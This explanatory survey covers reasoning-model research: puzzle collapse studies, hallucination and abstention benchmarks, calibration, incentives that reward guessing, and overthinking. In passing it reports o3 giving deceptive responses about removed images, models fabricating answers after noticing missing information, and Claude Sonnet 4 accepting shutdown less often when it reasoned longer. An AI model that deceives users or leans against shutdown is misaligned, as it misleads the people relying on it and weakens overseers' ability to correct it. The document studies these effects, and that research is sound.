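| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2 | 79.0 | 94.5 | 91.0 |

The 8-puzzle figures are hard to interpret because a model could score 100% on the unsolvable problems by calling every problem unsolvable. GPT-5.1 may have given up on many solvable ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's results on the logic puzzles are more convincing because it did well on both the solvable and the unsolvable ones.

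### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models run into a basic limit as problems get harder. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one unit at a time, and used a simulator to check every move.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
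- **Checker Jumping.** A row of n red and n blue checkers swaps sides by sliding or jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A group of n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** This is a version of Blocksworld that asks for the shortest solution.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared two matched pairs of models on puzzles of increasing size: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model wrote 25 answers at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did clearly better. On the largest, every model scored close to zero, though the thinking models reached larger sizes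 before they failed. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need at least 127 and 255 moves.

The amount of reasoning grew with puzzle size up to about the point of collapse and then shrank, even though most answers were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped, and the models still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning models can scale.

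However, accuracy can collapse suddenly even if a model's error rate per move stays constant. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that solves 90% of six-disk puzzles would therefore solve 65% with eight disks, 18% with ten and 3% with eleven.

Still, a constant rate does not fit all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, add up over a long text until they produce a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and a number q for how many ways an answer can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

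accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Under this formula, a model that is right 99.3% of the time at one length would be right 71% of the time at twice that length and 27% at four times. With independent errors, it would still be right 98.6% and 97.2% of the time.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli gave R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models an explicit rule for every move of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed again and stayed close to the predicted curve. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Other causes could produce a similar curve, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

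### Replies and reruns

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. It estimated that a Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list of moves for more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Apple later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the corrected version of Lawsen's reply accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. It suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes an output that ends "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would explain an unfinished list, but not why the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

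*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Lawsen was right that Apple had counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing as failures. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and replied that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the rerun by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of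 difficulty, because a smaller boat leaves far fewer ways across.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two tests measure different things, because a model can know the method and still make mistakes when it writes out hundreds of moves.

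Apple's finding that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, even when the prompt supplied the method, has held up. None of these replies disputes that thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. However, the claim of a fundamental limit has not held up, as there is evidence that the point of collapse depends on the model and the task. La Malfa and colleagues report a 73% success rate for GPT-5-mini on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, and models have produced valid plans of more than 200 steps in the competition domains.

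The shrinking effort is harder to explain. One possible cause is that GRPO provides no training signal about correctness on problems a model always fails, so it doesn't reinforce continued work on them. Nobody has tested this explanation on these puzzles, and Anthropic and OpenAI may use other algorithms. Effort also doesn't always shrink. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the planning problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

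### Mathematics in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI systems were producing correct arguments far longer than any of these puzzle solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

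Without a checker, a model would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing a proof that long without a mistake. Lean makes such reliability unnecessary because it rejects any line that does not follow, and the model can then try again, so almost no errors need to remain in the finished proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction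 Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

These results show what the best systems of 2026 could do, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the systems also had more scale and better tools than o1-preview. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Expert guidance explains much less of OpenAI's results, since OpenAI used only one prompt each for most of its problems.

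## Questions the model cannot answer: hallucination and abstention

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card describing their safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). One test was PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. On this test, o3 hallucinated (presented false or invented statements as fact) about twice as often as the older reasoning model o1, and o4-mini did so three times as often as o1.

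| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

OpenAI published the first two columns. The remainder should be roughly the share of questions on which the model *abstained*, or declined to answer. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the rates, but o3's two figures on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions.

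OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The figures fit this. Out of every 100 questions, o1 attempted about 63 and o3 about 92, and o3 gave about 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. For o4-mini, OpenAI pointed to the model's size, because smaller models know less about the world. It also said it needed more research to understand the results.

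OpenAI has kept PersonQA private. Willison (2025) could find no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result is also weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training, because o1 had that training too.

### OpenAI's models after o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a comparison with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. The results below are for SimpleQA without web access, and the remainder is again calculated from the other two columns.

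| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

GPT-4o gave more wrong answers than o3 and almost never abstained, so guessing instead of abstaining predates reasoning models. The two small models differ most. GPT-5 thinking-mini answered about as many questions correctly as o4-mini but declined to answer about half, and so gave almost two thirds fewer wrong answers.

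The pattern was similar in real ChatGPT conversations, where the models could search the web. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same release, 12.9% of GPT-4o's factual claims contained an error, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5 thinking. A language model graded the claims, and it agreed with human graders 75% of the time.

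OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking partly on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. In one test, OpenAI asked both GPT-5-thinking and the earlier o3 about images it had removed. o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

Aigazine, a news site, reports that in a later OpenAI test, the share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

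An outside test gives less flattering results. In November 2025, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. By this measure, o1's rate on PersonQA would be 30% (16 out of 53) and o3's 80% (33 out of 41). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate on AA-Omniscience of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

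OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. However, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

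By late 2026, some models hallucinated far less than Astra had in September. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for AA-Omniscience version 1.1 lists Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%. But a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of its answers correct.

### AbstentionBench

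The questions in PersonQA and SimpleQA have answers that a model may not know. Other questions have no answer, like the impossible Blocksworld goals that o1-preview mostly failed to recognise. Still others leave out something the model needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight, which a reliable model would ask for.

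AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues created the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems. Their main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

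One study compared two models with reasoning models built from them: Llama 3.3 70B with a version distilled from R1, and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1. Abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training, where the reasoning models often made up information missing from the questions.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of word problems and got worse on another. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend, while changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

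Both reasoning models in the matched pairs learned by imitating worked reasoning, so the 24% figure does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a series of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released a version after every stage of training. Abstention generally improved as the models learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It fell after reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for clear-cut answers leads them to also answer questions that have no clear-cut answer.

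The ordinary models were not good at abstaining either. None led on every dataset, and Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored about the same on average. OpenAI later ran the benchmark on its own models and measured recall of 44% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5 thinking.

### Questions about things that do not exist

To ensure that their questions had no answers, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented the subjects for *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real names into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

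The table gives hallucination rates on invented terms, in per cent.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
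| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the reasoning and ordinary models they compare are not matched pairs. The R1-distilled model did much worse than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it is more than four times as large. Size may explain some of that gap, because in both model families where Jung and Gonen compared sizes, the largest model did worse than some smaller ones. Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rates of all, and in one case placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York.

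gpt-oss-20B had lower rates at medium reasoning effort than at low, but the figures include only responses that reached a final answer. At medium effort the model often ran past its token limit, possibly most often on the names it found hardest, so the lower rates may not mean that more reasoning helped.

At medium effort, gpt-oss-20B wrongly accepted an invented term only 2.4% of the time when asked whether it existed, but gave a meaning for it 41% of the time when asked what it meant. The second question implies that the term exists, and the model often accepted this even when it could have recognised the term as unknown.

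Abstaining more often is not always an improvement. The models that most reliably declined to discuss invented things also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false claims about something else.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested more directly whether reasoning models already identify questions they should not answer. Its main example asks what a 36-minute payphone call costs if the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but leaves out the initial rate. In its reasoning, a Qwen3 model routinely identifies the omission within a few sentences, then assumes a rate and calculates an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

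Li and Gu first tried a two-sentence instruction telling the model to answer if the question was answerable from the information given, and otherwise to abstain. They then trained the model to behave the same way without the instruction:

1. The model wrote 32 responses to the payphone problem with no instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which did have the instruction, assigned its own probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in those responses.
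3. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

They repeated this for only ten updates, all on the same problem, without telling the model whether the problem was answerable. They then tested it on 744 other questions. The table shows the percentage of these it handled correctly, which meant solving the answerable ones and abstaining on the rest.

| Model | Method | Answerable | Unanswerable |
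|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction | 90.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on one problem | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on one problem | 89.1 | 85.9 |

After ten updates on one arithmetic problem with a missing rate, a model abstained more often in history and graduate-level science. So little training is unlikely to have taught it to spot missing information in those subjects. More likely, the models could already detect the gap, and the training changed how they responded to it. When Li and Gu instead trained Qwen3-4B on the same problem with the rate restored, its score on unanswerable questions did not improve.

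The training also made Qwen3-4B abstain on 3.2% of the answerable questions, which it had never done before. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved less from the training than from the instruction alone.

Missing information in a question is also easier to notice than a gap in the model's knowledge. A careful reader can see that the payphone problem omits the rate, but a question about a person's birthplace does not show whether the model has learned the answer. Li and Gu's result therefore does not establish that o3 could identify which PersonQA questions it would get wrong.

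### When thinking helps a model abstain

Reasoning does not always make abstention worse. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, the outcome is clear in one version and impossible to determine in the other, for example because a wall hides a collision or the video stops while dice are still tumbling. Some pairs use the same video but replace the question with an unanswerable one.

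These are the percentages of unanswerable cases on which each model abstained. In the last two columns, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | No thinking | Thinking | No thinking, instructed | Thinking, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 49 | 63 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL | 38 | 29 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-5 (none and high effort) | 12 | 10 | 66 | 57 |

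Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more on all four parts of the benchmark but hardly changed how often it abstained on answerable videos. For Qwen3-VL, which has separate thinking and ordinary versions, adding the instruction reversed the effect of thinking. GPT-5 abstained slightly less with reasoning, and clearly less when it also had the instruction.

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a developer trained the reasoning. This is plausible, but Google and OpenAI do not publish enough about their training for others to test it. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL behaved much like the models tested in AbstentionBench. In 24% of the sampled cases where it answered but should have abstained, its reasoning contained doubts that were missing from its answer.

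Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used open models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, so they could compare training methods directly. They grouped reasoning models by whether developers had trained them on reasoning examples, with reinforcement learning, or with both in turn. The table gives accuracy for some of the pairs on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions.

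| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
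| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B and R1-distilled Llama | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both examples and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained only with reinforcement learning mostly got worse, and average accuracy fell for all five trained only on examples. Yao and colleagues found that models with just one kind of training tended to repeat the same flawed line of thought. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also sometimes gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

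This is a reason not to apply AbstentionBench's 24% to every reasoning model. Both of its reasoning models learned only from examples, whereas R1 and other flagship models also had reinforcement learning. But Yao and colleagues measured only correct answers, and false answers can increase at the same time. On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. R1's higher accuracy therefore shows that it recalled more facts, but not whether it abstained when it should have. Tülu 3 also learned from examples before its reinforcement learning, and its abstention still fell.

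### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers.

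Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to solve a problem and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

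Greater accuracy does not explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B and a version distilled from R1 were about equally accurate, at 71.8% and 72.7%, but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. For more than 80% of the questions, Qwen2.5 gave its confidence as around 85% or 95%, the two highest levels it normally used. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still better calibrated.

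The improvement seems to come from the written reasoning. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models wrote more. It got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed passages where the models explored alternatives or went back over their work. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing examples of this kind of reasoning.

This does not contradict AbstentionBench, because a well-calibrated model can still answer every question. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to its answers on half of them and gets 45 of those 50 right. It assigns 20% confidence to the other 50 and gets 10 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it answers every question without giving its confidence, it gives 45 wrong answers. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, it gives only 5.

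Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked only the question and checked whether the model abstained. The other experiments fit this distinction, since models could usually recognise an invented term when asked whether it existed, and most abstained much more often when an instruction allowed it. The evidence suggests that reasoning often gives a model better information about its own uncertainty, but that its training does not necessarily make it act on that information unprompted.

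### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its average score. On a question with four choices, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering becomes

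p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct should then answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3, and 90% when it loses 9.

The penalty also changes which model looks better. Applied to the PersonQA results, it gives these scores per 100 questions.

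| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 47 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 31 | 26 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | −40 |

o3 leads when wrong answers are free, but o1 overtakes it once each one costs more than about 0.7 points. Neither model knew about a penalty when it answered, so the table shows the value of the answers they gave, not how they would have behaved under different rules.

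*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It proposes that tests state a confidence target and penalise wrong answers accordingly. OpenAI wrote in a post the same month, quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, that most evaluations measure performance in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

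The same scoring directly affects reasoning training, where a verifiable reward is often the only measure of success. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard question under GRPO, and 2 are correct, 10 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each wrong answer or abstention gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If wrong answers instead score −1, the advantages become +2.12 for correct answers, +0.71 for abstentions and −0.71 for wrong answers. Training then makes abstention more likely on this question, where only 2 of the model's 12 attempts were right.

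An experiment by Yin and colleagues, described in Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), suggests that the habit of answering every question can spread to tool use. They used reinforcement learning to train models on school word problems that involved no tools. Afterwards, the models were more likely to call tools that did not exist. Ravikumar argues that the training had taught them always to produce an answer.

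The 2023 models had the same incentive in a weaker form. Developers compared them on tests that give no credit for abstaining, such as GSM8K and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. But much of their final training came from human ratings, and a person can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake. A rule that only compares the final answer with a known solution marks both as wrong. This may be why abstention in Tülu 3 generally improved during preference training and fell when training switched to the verifiable reward.

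Developers can discourage guessing by changing how they score answers. The AA-Omniscience benchmark already subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 thinking for admitting failure. If SimpleQA also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5 thinking-mini would score −4, even though o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly.

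## Easy questions: overthinking, missed instructions and inconsistency

A verifiable reward usually doesn't depend on how long an answer is or whether it follows the user's other instructions. Longer reasoning is often worth the added computation on hard problems. But on questions that a 2023 model could already answer, a reasoning model may use far more computation to reach the same result, or occasionally a worse one.

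### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary and reasoning models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average, or about 20 times as many. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, reached the answer within 39 tokens and then wrote twelve more solutions, for a total of 901 tokens. The extra solutions included checking the sum by subtraction and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

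This habit's value differed greatly between easy and hard tests. The table compares ASDiv, a set of primary-school word problems, with 500 competition problems from MATH.

| Model | ASDiv, accuracy (%) | ASDiv, tokens | MATH500, accuracy (%) | MATH500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 95.6 | 166 | 75.4 | 553 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9 | 742 | 93.0 | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 845 | 96.4 | 2,704 |

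R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on both tests. It scored 21 points higher on the competition problems and 1.5 points higher on the school problems (ASDiv). The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, but an ordinary model clearly had little left to gain on ASDiv. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports a similar score for GPT-4o, which answered 95.3% of the benchmark's easy questions correctly without any thinking tokens, but only 9.8% of the hard ones.

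When a reasoning model's response contained a correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. The models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per response on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its responses to hard problems were longer.

GRPO may explain this. If all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, every advantage is zero, so the update does not favour an answer that stops after 39 tokens over one that continues to 901. Training on harder questions rewards checking, and the habit probably carries over to easy ones. The length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO may also contribute. Much of the extra text was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own correct answers with the redundant solutions removed, which cut its output on MATH500 by 48.6% without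 loss of accuracy.

### When more reasoning goes with more mistakes

For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues sampled 50 answers from R1 to each problem of the 2024 AIME and sorted them by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy followed the same curve when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 was always right with up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve, however long its answer was.

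This does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty, but an attempt that starts badly may run long because the model is still trying to recover. Marjanović and colleagues found responses of this kind. They also found responses in which the extra reasoning did harm, because R1 reached the correct answer, wrongly rejected it while checking, and settled on a different one.

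Limiting the reasoning is a better test of cause and effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens of reasoning when given no limit. Marjanović and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various lengths, made R1 answer from what it had written so far, and found that they could remove nearly half of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. So most of the later reasoning on these problems was unnecessary, but it was not making R1 less accurate.

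R1 also wrote much more when a question came with irrelevant information. It used about 199 tokens on a factual question when the accompanying passage contained the answer, and 1,311 when the passage was irrelevant. With irrelevant passages, R1 wrote that it did not know the answer in 94% of cases, and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, did so in 93%.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one method, they changed the reasoning budget or effort setting. In the other, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. As with the AIME result, this second method leaves doubt about whether longer reasoning causes the drop in accuracy.

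In the simplest task, researchers tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant statements about probability or fragments of Python code, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning budget grew, accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The model kept returning to the irrelevant material in its reasoning, sometimes after it had considered the simple answer.

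R1's accuracy fell more steeply, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest when there were five probability statements. But this fall appeared only when the researchers ranked answers by length. Changing R1's budget made no clear difference, so R1 may have written longer answers because it was already confused.

OpenAI's o3 resisted the distractions better, but it had trouble with a variant of the task in which the question resembles a famous paradox. One version mentions a room of people and a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more irrelevant statements, apparently because these made the birthday paradox harder to recognise. The researchers suggest that training may have encouraged models to identify a known problem and apply its usual solution.

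Two other tasks were less trivial. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely corrected this. The other task used logic puzzles about who has which property. Longer answers were less accurate in every model examined in detail, and in them the models often tested every arrangement and doubted sound deductions. Changing the reasoning budget on these puzzles gave mixed results.

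Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of responses that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, for o3. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Some 2025 models, most clearly Claude Opus 4, showed inverse scaling, meaning their accuracy fell as they reasoned for longer, but researchers had to build tasks to find it. Accuracy stayed high on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests as reasoning grew longer.

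### Effort settings and adaptive thinking

One remedy is to reason less on easy questions. According to Anthropic's guide to adaptive thinking, newer models adjust how much they reason to each request, and a single conversation can contain replies with and without thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a developer sets a thinking budget in tokens, according to AWS. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 needs fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models at the same effort.

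Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens, the accuracy on a single try, and a stricter score, which requires a model to answer a question and three close variants of it correctly four times in a row each, for 16 correct answers in total.

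| Model | Effort | Thinking tokens | One try (%) | All 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | low | 14 | 94.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | xhigh | 204 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 125 | 91.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 2,951 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low | 0 | 88.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 1,838 | 94.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low | 601 | 92.9 | 70.2 |
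| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | xhigh | 13,775 | 92.5 | 68.9 |

Companies count tokens differently, so the fair comparison is between the two rows for each model. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 200 tokens even at very high effort, less than a quarter of what QwQ-32B-Preview used to answer 2 + 3. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen still overthought at its highest setting, where it wrote 23 times as much as at low effort and was no more accurate.

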